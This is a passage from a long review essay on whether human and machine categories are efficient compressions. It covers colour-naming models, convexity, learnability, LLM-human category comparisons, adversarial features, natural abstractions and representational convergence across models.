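| Transmission only | Efficient, but often simpler than human systems; about 6% ended with a single category |
| Communication only | More informative, but often more complex than any human system |
| Both | Efficient, within the human range of complexity and closer to human systems than the random vocabularies |

The combined process ended within the human range of complexity even when the networks could use 100 words. When it started from the efficient vocabularies that looked unlike any language, their average dissimilarity to the nearest human system fell from 0.38 to 0.25. With three words, most runs ended near systems found in human languages, and a minority ended near the optimum, which no language has. Human languages may have stopped at a good solution that is easier to reach than the best one. If so, we would need to know the process as well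 as the objective to predict their categories.

Results from other simulations also depend on how the agents interact. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained pairs of networks on a colour game and obtained complexity and accuracy much like those of human languages. They attribute this to discrete words rather than human biology, although Carlsson and colleagues point out that some of the categories differed from human ones. Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, first trained their networks on English colour names. Networks that then played with a single partner communicated well, but their categories became scattered across colour space. Playing with several listeners, and seeing rare colour words more often in the initial training, kept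 the categories closer to human ones. Efficient vocabularies may not require learning across generations, since the agents in *Agent-based imitation dynamics can yield efficiently compressed population-level vocabularies* (Imel, Futrell and colleagues, 2026) developed them by imitating each other.

### Convex categories

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed a different constraint, that natural categories are convex. A category is convex if everything between two of its members also belongs to it. If "green" is convex, for example, every shade between two green shades is also green. Colour categories in real languages are nearly convex.

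Imel and Zaslavsky found that efficiency distinguishes real colour systems from their rotations much better than convexity does. Only 13% of the real systems were more convex than all of their rotations. Convexity also does not guarantee efficiency, since many of the 971,525 perfectly convex colour systems they generated were highly inefficient.

Efficient categories also need not be convex. Imel and Zaslavsky give the example of telling a friend whether to walk straight (forwards or backwards) or turn (left or right). Grouping opposites was useless in the four-hue example, but it becomes the better choice if the four points are directions, and forwards and backwards count as the same meaning, as do left and right. The words "straight" and "turn" then carry 1 bit of information about the direction at a complexity of 1 bit, while grouping neighbours carries none. Only the assumption about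 which points are alike has changed. Languages have non-convex categories too. Northern Paiute, for example, has kinship terms that a grandparent and grandchild use for each other.

The distribution of needs can have an equally large effect. In *When Efficient Communication Explains Convexity*, Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) built a small world with meanings numbered from −10 to 10, in which each number and its negative mean the same thing. When speakers needed all the meanings equally often, more efficient vocabularies tended to be more convex, with a correlation of 0.78. When −10 and 10 accounted for 91% of the need, the correlation was −0.95. Efficient vocabularies use one word for both, although they lie at opposite ends of the line. In the colour data, the correlation between efficiency and convexity was only 0.30.

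### Ease of learning

People may have the categories they have simply because those are the easiest to learn. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026), a short book, reviews evidence for both this explanation and the one from efficiency. Much of the evidence concerns quantifiers, words such as "all" and "few". Simple quantifiers tend to be monotone. "Many" is monotone because if many people ride a heavy bike, then many people ride a bike. No known language has a simple word for "an even number of", which is not monotone.

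Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik found that neural networks learned a made-up word meaning "at least 4" faster than one meaning "at least 6 or at most 2". Networks also learned convex colour systems better than less convex ones. Networks are useful for these tests because they start without a language, while adults may learn a new word by matching it to one they know. The review also describes experiments in which people and baboons learned convex rules more easily than non-convex ones. Not every universal fits this pattern. Simple quantifiers are conservative, meaning that the truth of "all dogs bark" depends only on the dogs, not on other things that bark, but networks did not learn conservative quantifiers more easily.

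Learnability alone doesn't explain human colour systems. Carlsson and colleagues divided the colour chart into equal vertical strips by hue. The resulting systems were convex and as easy for a network to learn as human ones, but they were not especially efficient and did not resemble those of any language.

Van de Pol and colleagues wrote tens of thousands of quantifiers in a logical language and found that those with the universal properties had shorter descriptions on average. According to the review, ease of learning predicted how monotone a quantifier was better than this description length did. But the study behind that comparison measured ease of learning by the area under the network's loss curve, which is close to the prequential measure of description length used by Blier and Ollivier and by Marty and colleagues. The comparison is therefore partly between two measures of description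 length, and the one based on a network's training predicted monotonicity better than the one based on a logical language that researchers wrote. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik themselves say that explanations based on ease of learning and on description length are closely linked, and that different learning mechanisms could favour different meanings.

### What the researchers supply

Every test of the bottleneck model begins with a space of meanings, a distribution of needs and a relevance variable. Zaslavsky and colleagues acknowledge in the container study that researchers must specify the meanings and needs separately for each domain. In the colour model, the relevance variable is perceived colour. *Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck* instead uses the kind of object, so a colour word is good if it helps to tell apples from bananas in photographs.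 This approach had some success in finding colour classes like those of human languages, but the paper also discusses its shortcomings.

Compression may explain part of one input, the way people confuse similar things. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed that generalisation from one stimulus to another falls off exponentially with the psychological distance between them. Chris Sims derived this law from rate-distortion theory in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception* (2018). Let d(x,y) be the cost of mistaking x for y. A perceptual system that can transmit only a limited number of bits, and that keeps the average cost as low as possible, will respond to x as if it were y with probability

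p(y|x) = p(y) · 2^(−β d(x,y)) / N(x)

where N(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A standard measure of generalisation compares mistakes with correct responses:

G(x,y) = √[ p(y|x) p(x|y) / (p(x|x) p(y|y)) ]

When we substitute the first formula into the second, the terms p(x), p(y), N(x) and N(y) all cancel. If correct responses cost nothing and a mistake costs the same in both directions, what remains is

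G(x,y) = 2^(−β d(x,y))

At β = 1, each extra unit of cost halves generalisation. This gives Shepard's law if the cost rises in proportion to psychological distance, and a bell curve if it rises with the square of the distance. Sims argues that the law should hold for artificial systems as well as biological ones. But the derivation takes the costs as given, so two systems could both obey the law and still differ in which things they treat as alike.

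Communicative needs can partly be studied independently. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) state their conclusion in their title, *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need*. Twomey, Roberts and colleagues estimated needs separately for different languages and found the greatest need for the colours of conspicuous objects, including ripe fruits that primates eat. Needs also varied with geography, and accounting for this variation improved predictions of how a language maps colours to words. Regier and colleagues found that languages in cold regions are less likely to use one word for both ice and snow. A system that shares our perception but communicates about different things could therefore have different efficient categories.

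Tests in social domains have so far concerned pronouns and kinship, where roles in a conversation or places in a family tree give researchers a ready-made space of possible meanings. The review also covers modal words such as "must" and "may", which can express obligation and permission. In that work, researchers study how a word combines the strength of a claim (necessity or possibility) with its type (such as knowledge or rules), not which acts people consider obligatory. Neither the review's summary of its case studies nor Imel and Zaslavsky's list of domains includes moral words such as "fair" or "cruel".

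Researchers could study moral words as they studied containers, by asking people to sort descriptions of acts into piles, but people would use their moral concepts to do the sorting. If the words were near the efficiency limit, we would know that moral vocabulary summarises those judgements efficiently, but not why people make them. Different words would be efficient for a learner that judged similarity differently, such as one that grouped a white lie with a fraud because both contain a false statement.

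## Comparisons of trained models' categories with people's

Language models learn from text in which people have already sorted the world into categories. Two studies tested whether the models end up with the same categories, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Shani, LeCun and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, concluded that models compress more than people do, and that human categories are inefficient by comparison. Imel and Zaslavsky, in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, started from evidence that human colour vocabularies are nearly optimal and found that some models move towards vocabularies of the same kind. Most of the conflict arises because the two studies counted different things as errors.

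### Nouns in 34 categories

In the 1970s, psychologists asked people how typical things are of their categories. An orange is a typical fruit, for example, and a squash is not. Shani and colleagues digitised three of these datasets, two by Eleanor Rosch and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. They compared the ratings with embeddings from more than 40 language models. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside a model. The model looks up a static embedding before it processes any text, while contextual embeddings come from later layers.

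They grouped the embeddings with k-means, which sorts points into K groups so that each point is close to its group's average, and set K to the number of human categories. They then compared these groups with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings, and found a value of about 0.55. A table in the appendix gives much lower values for static embeddings, from about 0 to 0.29. The evidence that models agree with people more than chance would predict is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular level of agreement.

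Size was not the main factor in how closely a model's categories agreed with people's. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, often agreed with people as closely as models a hundred times larger did. BERT is an encoder, which reads the words on both sides of a gap, whereas most of the other models only predict the next word. Encoders also agreed with people more closely in a comparison of models with matched training data, so models of different designs can learn different categories from similar text.

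The test also made agreement easier, because the researchers supplied the number of categories and every item belonged to one of them. They did not test whether k-means would find furniture and birds in a model's full vocabulary, which includes words like "Tuesday" and "although". The agreement shows that the distinctions people make can be recovered from the embeddings, but not that a model would group things this way without that help.

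Shani and colleagues then measured how close each item's embedding was to the embedding of its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated this closeness with people's typicality ratings. The table gives the rank correlations for three models' static embeddings.

| Model | Rosch (1973) | Rosch (1975) | McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
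| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

The correlations were no better in the layers whose clusters agreed best with human categories. They were −0.11, 0.02 and 0.05 for Llama 3, and −0.12, 0.15 and 0.03 for BERT-large. A layer can therefore separate birds from furniture about as people do without placing "robin" closer to "bird" than "penguin" is.

Word2Vec, a simple method from 2013 that learns word vectors from neighbouring words, beat every large language model in the study on all three datasets. Text therefore evidently contains information about typicality. Large models may fail to learn it, but it seems more likely that they store it in some form other than closeness to the category's name, since their embeddings must also support many other predictions. A low correlation on any one measure is thus weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. *Beyond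 a Bag of Features* (2026) tries a different measure, which breaks a model's activity into simpler features and compares which are active for each word.

The researchers also followed one model, OLMo-7B, through 57 training checkpoints. Agreement with human categories rose quickly at first and then slowly, while the layer with the strongest agreement shifted from layer 28, deep in the network, towards the middle. Broad categories thus appeared early, as one would expect if they take few bits to describe and improve many predictions. But Shani and colleagues did not measure what learning each category required, as Marty and colleagues did for colours and shapes, so the trajectory doesn't test that explanation.

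### Scoring human categories in a model's space

The claim that models compress more than people rests on a single score for any set of categories C of the items X:

L = I(X;C) + β · D

Here D is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the average embedding of its category. Shani and colleagues set β to 1. Lower scores are better. K-means clusters scored lower than human categories for most values of K. Static embeddings gave the lowest scores, with contextual ones in between. Shani and colleagues take this as a sign that human categories also serve other purposes, such as flexible inference and communication, and are somewhat less efficient as a result.

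Calculating D for human categories requires an embedding for every item, and the psychologists' datasets contain none. The paper doesn't explicitly state which embeddings it used, but its definitions include only the models' own, so it almost certainly scored human categories in the models' spaces. That gives the models' clusters a built-in advantage, because k-means groups items to make D as small as it can. For a given number of categories, no human grouping can have a lower D than the best grouping k-means could find.

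An invented example shows how large the advantage can be. Suppose a model places six animals along a line, with the robin at 0, sparrow at 1, penguin at 6, trout at 7, cod at 8 and salmon at 9. People group the first three as birds and the others as fish. K-means with two groups puts the penguin with the fish. Now suppose people, judging by similarity, would place the penguin at 2 and leave the rest where they are.

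| Grouping | I(X;C), in bits | L in the model's space | L in people's space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and fish | 1 | 4.78 | 1.67 |
| Robin and sparrow, and everything else | 0.92 | 1.83 | 5.83 |

Each grouping performs best, by a wide margin, in the space it came from. Groups of unequal size also have a slightly lower I(X;C), and k-means can vary group sizes to fit the embeddings, whereas the human categories have fixed sizes.

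The result therefore shows only that human categories are not the tightest clusters in a model's embedding space, which already follows from the agreement below 1 in the first finding. It does not establish that people compress less. Shani and colleagues also report that human categories have higher entropy within clusters, but they compute that from the embeddings too, so the same objection seems to apply.

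The score has other weaknesses. It adds bits to squared distances, so unless the researchers rescale the embeddings, doubling every number in them quadruples the distance term, D, and changes the balance between the two terms. A model can also get a low score where it has learned less. Words in Spanish, German, Italian and Russian were more compressed than English words, especially in the smallest models, and the researchers attributed this to a shortage of training text in those languages. Among 13 models, the score had no significant correlation with results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (−0.20). Conklin and colleagues, by contrast, found that a model's closeness to optimal compression predicts its performance on many benchmarks. They measured compression relative to what a model has to predict, while Shani and colleagues did not include a relevance variable of this kind.

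### Colour names in 39 models

Imel and Zaslavsky used the model of colour naming that Zaslavsky and colleagues had built for human languages, and the same 330 colour chips. They showed each chip to 39 language models, either as an image or as its red, green and blue values, and asked for one of 14 English colour words.

Many of the models produced no coherent colour vocabulary. Larger models did better, as did models given extra training to follow requests (instruction tuning). Google's Gemini 2.0 and Gemma 3 27B came close to the English system, although no model matched it exactly. A few models drew boundaries unlike those of English but similar to those of other human languages. Olmo 2 32B's colour categories, for instance, resembled those of Mayoruna, a language in the World Color Survey.

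Across saved checkpoints, Olmo 2 32B improved mostly late in training, in a large jump after the first 1,000 steps of a second training stage that included instruction data. In OLMo-7B, agreement with human noun categories rose early. Distinctions may therefore be present inside a model long before it uses them to answer questions, though this is only a suggestion because the models and categories differed.

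A model that names colours in English may just be repeating what it has read, so Imel and Zaslavsky also tested the four best models with invented words such as "Tovo" and "Feglu". They repeated the human transmission experiment of Xu, Dowman and Griffiths as closely as they could, with a model in place of each participant. The prompt lists each colour as three numbers with its invented name, six colours per word, but calls the numbers "features" and never mentions colour.

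Every generation in the chain is the same model with the same weights and a different prompt, so the chain brings out preferences the model already has. Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that if all the learners in a chain share the same prior beliefs and reason by Bayes' rule, the languages they produce eventually reflect only those beliefs.

All four models' vocabularies moved towards the efficiency limit, mostly within about four generations, and came to resemble human ones. But only Gemini 2.0 ended with vocabularies across the whole range of complexity that human languages cover. Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B settled on vocabularies at the simple end. Many of their chains first became more complex, reached the limit, and then became simpler while staying close to it. Four smaller models did much worse. Of their 20 chains, 19 ended with one word for everything and the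 other ended with two.

A single word for everything counts as perfectly efficient by the bottleneck measure, so efficiency cannot distinguish a model with human-like categories from one that has lost all its distinctions. The range of complexity is more informative.

The simple vocabularies may also reflect how well the models remembered the examples more than what concepts they have. With 14 words, the prompt contained 84 examples, and only Gemini 2.0 ever passed a check that it could recall them, though not every time. Imel and Zaslavsky compared the models with a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each colour the name of the most similar example. Gemini's 14-word vocabularies were more efficient and more human-like than the rule's, while the other three models' were less human-like than the rule's. These models all date from early 2025 or earlier, and since larger models did better,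 newer ones may well cover the human range too.

Gemini's categories also fitted the irregularities of human colour space. When Imel and Zaslavsky shifted its final vocabularies around the hue circle, the vocabularies became less efficient and less like human ones. The researchers conclude that the models have a human-like preference for efficient categories and are not merely copying their training data. Because the words were invented, the models can't simply have copied English colour names, but they could still have recognised three numbers as a colour and drawn on distinctions learned from people's writing.

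Two results suggest that the models don't have a general ability to group things efficiently. All four models got worse at naming colours in English when Imel and Zaslavsky gave the colours as coordinates in CIELAB, the perceptual colour space, instead of as red, green and blue values. CIELAB coordinates should have helped a model with a general ability to group efficiently. The models may have done better with red, green and blue values because these probably appear next to colour names far more often online. Gemini also had trouble categorising Shepard circles, which vary in size and angle, when they were given as pairs of numbers, and it formed regular categories only when given images. Those categories used both size and angle, while most of the human chains ended up using only one of the two.

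Imel and Zaslavsky accept that the origin of the models' preference is unclear. If the preference comes from human text, the models are evidence that efficient categories can pass from people to machines through language, but they provide little evidence about which categories a learner without human data would form.

### Why human categories look efficient in one study and not in the other

Both studies measure complexity as the mutual information between things and their categories. Almost everything else differs:

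| | Shani and colleagues | Imel and Zaslavsky |
|---|---|---|
| Things to categorise | Nouns, mostly concrete | Colour chips |
| Relevance variable | None | The colour the speaker has in mind |
| Error from grouping two things | Squared distance between model embeddings | Difference between the speaker's and the listener's idea of the colour, based on human perception |
| How often each thing matters | All equally | By estimated communicative need |
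| Value of β | 1 | Fitted to each vocabulary |
| Standard of comparison | Clusters fitted to the same embeddings | The best possible vocabularies |

The result of the comparison depends most on where the similarities come from. Human categories look efficient when the distortion measure comes from human perception and inefficient when it comes from a model's embeddings, just as the ranking of the two animal groupings reversed in the invented example.

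The treatment of β matters as well. If Imel and Zaslavsky had fixed β at 1, where nothing beats a single word for everything, every real language would have looked too complex. They asked instead whether each language is the best available for its own balance between simplicity and accuracy. (The two values of β multiply different quantities, so they are not directly comparable.)

The domain probably matters less. The container study found near-optimal categories for household objects, which are closer to Rosch's nouns than colours are, but it measured similarity by how people sorted photographs into piles. A fair test of whether models or people compress more would score both sets of categories in both spaces for the same nouns, which neither study does.

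### Judgements of similarity

Researchers can also compare similarities without dividing items into categories. In a common method, representational similarity analysis, they list how similar the items in each pair are for people, make the same list for a model, and correlate the two lists.

A model's distances between items can correlate highly with people's even when the two disagree completely within categories. Suppose people and a model both put each of three birds at a distance of 10 from each of three fish. Within each group, people's three distances are 1, 2 and 3, and the model has the same distances in reverse order, so the pair people find most alike is the pair the model places furthest apart. The correlation is −1 within each group but 0.97 over all 15 pairs, because the nine distances between birds and fish dominate the result.

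This may help to explain a mixed result from vision. *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* compares over 200 trained networks with macaques, US adults and children, and the Tsimane, an Indigenous people of Bolivia. All of them had to choose the picture that best matched a sample in three tasks. The tasks drew on the meaning of the pictures, the regularity of shapes and the relations between objects, in order of increasing abstraction. The more abstract the task, the further the networks' and monkeys' choices departed from those of adults. Yet similarity analysis found internal structure that the networks shared with every human group.

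The study interprets this as an overlap in cognitive strategy, and proposes that networks that don't behave like people may resemble earlier stages of development or evolution. A less ambitious reading is that networks and people arrange pictures in broadly the same way, but use different details of that arrangement when a task requires a relation such as "same" or "different". The networks' agreement with people also varied with their architecture, size and training, and with whether they had learned from language.

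Comparing similarities one level of abstraction at a time avoids some of the ambiguity. *Data Repository for the "Levels" dataset*, by Frieda Born and colleagues, contains judgements in which people picked the odd one out of several images at different levels. A set of two dogs and a car tests a broad distinction, and a set of three dogs tests a fine one. The data supported *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which found that standard vision models do not capture all of these levels. Models trained to imitate human judgements agreed with people more and handled unfamiliar images better. The networks were therefore able to learn an arrangement closer to the human one, but ordinary training had not pushed them strongly enough towards it.

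*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) makes a similar comparison for language models. It builds one map of everyday objects for people and one for each model, using their judgements about sets of three objects, then rotates and rescales the maps to see how well they fit. It also measures how far each object's position in a model's map is from its position in the human map, and tests whether properties such as typicality predict that distance. This test can show whether the misplaced objects are mostly unusual members of their categories, which a measure of overall fit cannot.

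### Features and concepts that people lack

All these comparisons start from categories or items that people chose, so they more easily find human concepts that a model lacks than concepts that only the model has. Räz (2023) argues in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* that methods for finding concepts inside networks have the same limitation. Network dissection, for example, matches a neuron's activity against a fixed list of labelled things, so it cannot detect a concept missing from the list. Letting people inspect the images that activate a neuron doesn't fully solve the problem. Bau and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect aeroplanes in a network trained to recognise places such as hangars. Räz points out that the network may instead detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars, which in those photographs is nearly always an aeroplane.

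Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Goh and colleagues suggested that a network might mix concepts this way to pack more of them into a limited number of neurons. If so, compression can make a single neuron's responses look alien even when the concepts it helps encode are ordinary.

Clearer evidence of unfamiliar features comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether such changes are meaningless noise. They slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training photograph until a network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, most of the new labels are wrong. A new network trained only on these photographs still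 classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

In a stricter version, all photographs of a class received the label of the same other class. A network that relied on visible shapes would have learned to give the wrong answer every time, but the new network was right 43.7% of the time. The invisible patterns must be real regularities that predict the class of new photographs. Ilyas and colleagues call them non-robust features because a tiny change to the image can reverse them.

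The information bottleneck gives a network no reason to avoid features that people cannot see, because the relevance variable is the label and such a feature may carry as many bits about it as the outline of a dog. Ordinary training on labels lacks the distortion measure that human vision imposes, which treats the original and the altered photograph as the same.

Changing what a network receives can change which features it uses. In *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) gave a classifier copies of each image at several resolutions and combined the predictions of several of its layers. When they searched for image changes that would change the classifier's answer to a different class, they found that they had to add something people could recognize as resembling that class. This suggests that the classifier relied on features closer to the ones people use.

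Researchers disagree about how much closer this design brings a classifier's categories to people's. Later in 2024, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues showed in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that attacks adapted to the design removed most of its resistance to small changes in the input. One kind of search had found the readable errors but missed other weaknesses in the classifier.

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, became stronger than any human chess player by playing against itself, without any human examples. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that chess players do not have. They looked for directions in the network's activity that distinguished its chosen lines of play from inferior ones. They kept a direction only if another network could learn from examples of it and AlphaZero's own games accounted for it better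 than human games did.

Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to some of them, and attempted new positions of the same kinds. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying. The sample is small, but the result suggests that some concepts are unfamiliar because of people's experience, not because people can't learn them. The researchers had discarded every direction that they could not teach to another network, so AlphaZero may have other concepts that no grandmaster could learn.

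The various methods can therefore agree or disagree about the same model without contradiction, because each is sensitive to a different kind of difference:

| Method | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing clusters with human categories | Items in different groups | A different arrangement within a group |
| Correlating closeness with typicality | Different central members | Typicality that the model stores in another form |
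| Correlating all similarities at once | A different overall arrangement | Disagreements within categories |
| Naming, and passing names on | Different boundaries or numbers of words | Whether the boundaries come from human text |
| Altering and relabelling images | Reliance on patterns people cannot see | What those patterns are |
| Teaching extracted concepts to experts | Concepts that people lack but can learn | Concepts that people cannot learn |

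Clusters and similarities also depend on which items the researchers include. Rosch's lists contain things people had already classified, and a model could sort all of them correctly yet classify new things differently than people would. The relabelled photographs revealed such a difference because they separated the visible shape from the invisible pattern, two features that go together in ordinary images. Researchers need some idea of what else a model might be using before they can separate features deliberately, as Ilyas and colleagues did.

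## Comparisons between independently trained models

Researchers can compare trained models with one another without a list of human categories. If separately trained networks learn the same abstractions, something they share must be responsible. It could be a pressure to compress, but it could also be shared training data, a shared architecture or objective, or the world they all learn about.

Some researchers think that the world largely determines which abstractions networks learn. The information bottleneck needs a relevance variable Y, and the best summary changes with Y. But the choice of Y would hardly matter if almost everything a learner might want to predict depended on the same few facts. John Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) builds a research programme on this idea.

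### Information that matters far away

Wentworth's main example is a box of balls that bounce without losing energy. Each collision magnifies any small uncertainty about where the balls are, so soon nobody outside the box can predict their positions. Only the total energy, the number of balls and the volume stay the same. For a gas, these numbers determine the temperature and pressure, and a distant object can depend only on them. Similarly, a gear contains a huge number of moving atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to its angle of rotation.

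The natural abstraction hypothesis claims that most physical systems have a short summary of everything about them that is relevant far away, that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought, and that a wide variety of learners come to use roughly the same summaries. Wentworth regards the first two claims as empirical and hopes to prove theorems about the third. He proposed simulating physical systems in detail, calculating which information reaches distant parts, and checking whether people recognise the resulting summaries and whether networks trained in the simulation learn them.

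Any of the three claims could be false while the others hold. A system might have a short summary that no language has a word for. A learner might be too small to store the whole summary, and what it leaves out would depend on what it needs to predict.

### When one learner's concept must appear in another's

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a version of the third claim. Two learners make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two distant regions of a gas. Each learner explains the connection between the parts with its own hidden variable, called a latent. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

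Mediation: p(x₁, x₂ | λ) = p(x₁ | λ) p(x₂ | λ)

Redundancy: H(Λ|X₁) = H(Λ|X₂) = 0

Mediation means that, once you know Λ, learning about one part gives you no further information about the other. Redundancy means that you can work out Λ from either part alone. Temperature nearly meets both conditions. A thermometer gives nearly the same reading in either region, and for a given temperature, the molecules in one region move almost independently of those in the other.

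If the second learner uses any latent M that satisfies mediation, the theorem guarantees that M determines Λ. Redundancy makes Λ a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂. X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, so these two functions are also independent given M. Both functions equal Λ, so Λ is independent of itself given M. This is possible only if Λ is constant for each value of M.

No other kind of latent has this guarantee. The second learner could use X₁ or X₂ itself as its latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. For Λ to be recoverable in both cases, X₁ and X₂ must each determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

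The theorem also holds approximately. If Λ meets the redundancy condition to within ε_red bits and M meets the mediation condition to within ε_med bits, then

H(Λ|M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Most biases give the same majority, heads or tails, in both batches. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, so the theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines that majority to within 0.12 bits.

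Many pairs of variables have no useful natural latent. Suppose two fair coins agree 90% of the time. They share 0.53 bits of information, but no variable that you could work out exactly from either coin alone accounts for this information. If Λ is the first coin, it satisfies mediation, but knowing the second coin leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Λ. The bound allows an error of 0.94 bits in a latent that contains only 1 bit.

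Let X₁ be the input to an information bottleneck and X₂ the relevance variable. An exact natural latent, if one exists, keeps all the information that X₁ has about X₂ and nothing else. It is therefore the best summary for every β above 1, so the bottleneck singles out one abstraction without anyone having to fix the trade-off. The same was true of the split between dangerous and harmless objects, but with the two coins, the best summary changes with β. Wentworth and Lorell expect learners with limited bandwidth to represent natural latents for a related reason, but they offer this as an unproved intuition.

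The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The learners must agree on the probabilities of everything that can happen in X₁ and X₂, divide the world into the same two parts, and each have a latent that fully explains the connection between those parts. Two image classifiers with equal accuracy need not meet any of these conditions. The guarantee also covers translation only from M to Λ, because M may contain distinctions that Λ lacks. Even when a function from M to Λ exists, it may be very hard to find, as with the scrambled code for danger and edibility.

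### Convergence that depends on the learner

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay posted online in May 2026, defends the weaker claim that learners with similar data and pressures may arrive at similar abstractions, while a change of architecture or objective could lead them to others. It draws an analogy with evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both had to swim fast through water. But their shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look quite different.

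The essay describes compression as one of the most widespread of these pressures, because computation always uses energy. An apple has around 10²⁵ physical degrees of freedom, but a few numbers, such as its position and momentum, are enough for most purposes. The essay therefore predicts that even aliens would have concepts of objects and arithmetic, but that only learners that study human life would have concepts such as money and promises. Its main example of dependence on architecture is Fort and Lakshminarayanan's classifier, which made more human-like errors when it received images at several resolutions.

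The natural abstraction hypothesis and the weaker claim both predict that similar networks will converge, so finding that they do doesn't favour the hypothesis. To distinguish the two, researchers have to vary the learners. The difference matters most for concepts such as "good", where agreement in familiar cases might not hold if the training changed.

One commenter on the essay replied that the important pressures, to predict well and to save time and memory, are nearly universal. The commenter added that the hypothesis would lose the strength that makes it interesting if convergence required learners to share more than these pressures. All learners do have limited resources, but the resources needed to represent a given distinction vary between learners. Prequential code lengths depend on the network, so two networks can both save bits by dropping different distinctions. Shared pressures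 lead all learners to the same abstraction only if one candidate requires the fewest resources for every learner, or if prediction leaves no alternative, as with an exact natural latent.

Another commenter pointed out that colours that cluster tightly in red, green and blue values may not do so in hue, saturation and lightness. Natural clusters would then require natural coordinates. A defender of natural abstractions answered that information theory avoids the problem, because mutual information does not depend on the coordinates. That is true, but under mutual information alone, all 35 splits of the eight objects also had the same rate. In Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, the division of the world into X₁ and X₂ determines which abstractions are selected, and someone still has to choose that division.

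### Do better models become more alike?

The best-known evidence of convergence comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained on different data and with different objectives are approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

Their main measure asks whether two models agree about which inputs are close together. For each input i, let N_A(i) and N_B(i) be its k nearest neighbours in models A and B. The overlap is

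average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks represented images more similarly to one another than the weaker models did. They then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more often captions that were close together in its representation belonged to images that were close together in a vision model's representation.

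"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes for the similarity between models. Fewer representations are suitable for a model that has to solve many tasks. A larger model is more likely to be able to represent the best solution. Larger models also have a stronger simplicity bias, which further narrows the range of solutions they learn. Only the last is an argument from compression, and all three predict that larger, more capable models will be more alike, so we can't tell from that trend which of them is responsible.

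Their results also suggest that data and objectives matter. CLIP models, which learn from images paired with text, matched language models more closely than other vision models did, but the match weakened after further training to classify ImageNet photographs.

### Similarity that arises by chance

Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses the similarities between all pairs of inputs instead of only the nearest neighbours. It puts each model's similarities in a table, centres both tables, and calculates how closely they agree on a scale from 0 to 1. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why larger models score higher on such measures even when they have nothing in common.

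One is width. If you pair the inputs at random, the average CKA for n inputs is

√(d_A · d_B) / (n − 1)

where d_A and d_B are the effective numbers of dimensions in which the two models' activity varies. With 1,024 inputs and 100 effective dimensions in each model, unrelated representations score about 0.10. With 500 dimensions they score about 0.49. The other reason is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, and deeper models have more chances of a lucky one.

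Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling which caption went with which image and recalculating the best match many times. They took the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceeded as a threshold, and defined

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

with zero as the minimum. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration cut the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The models also disagreed about how far away the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close together, and found little evidence that they converge on the overall arrangement.

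Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation in which each model represents an object as a sum of a few attributes, such as "animal" and "furry", but different models weight the attributes differently. Objects that share many attributes would then be close together in every good model, though the distances would differ. To test this, they extracted sparse features, of which only a few are active for any object, and found that these usually matched better across models than the models' original activations did.

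### Why the global question is still open

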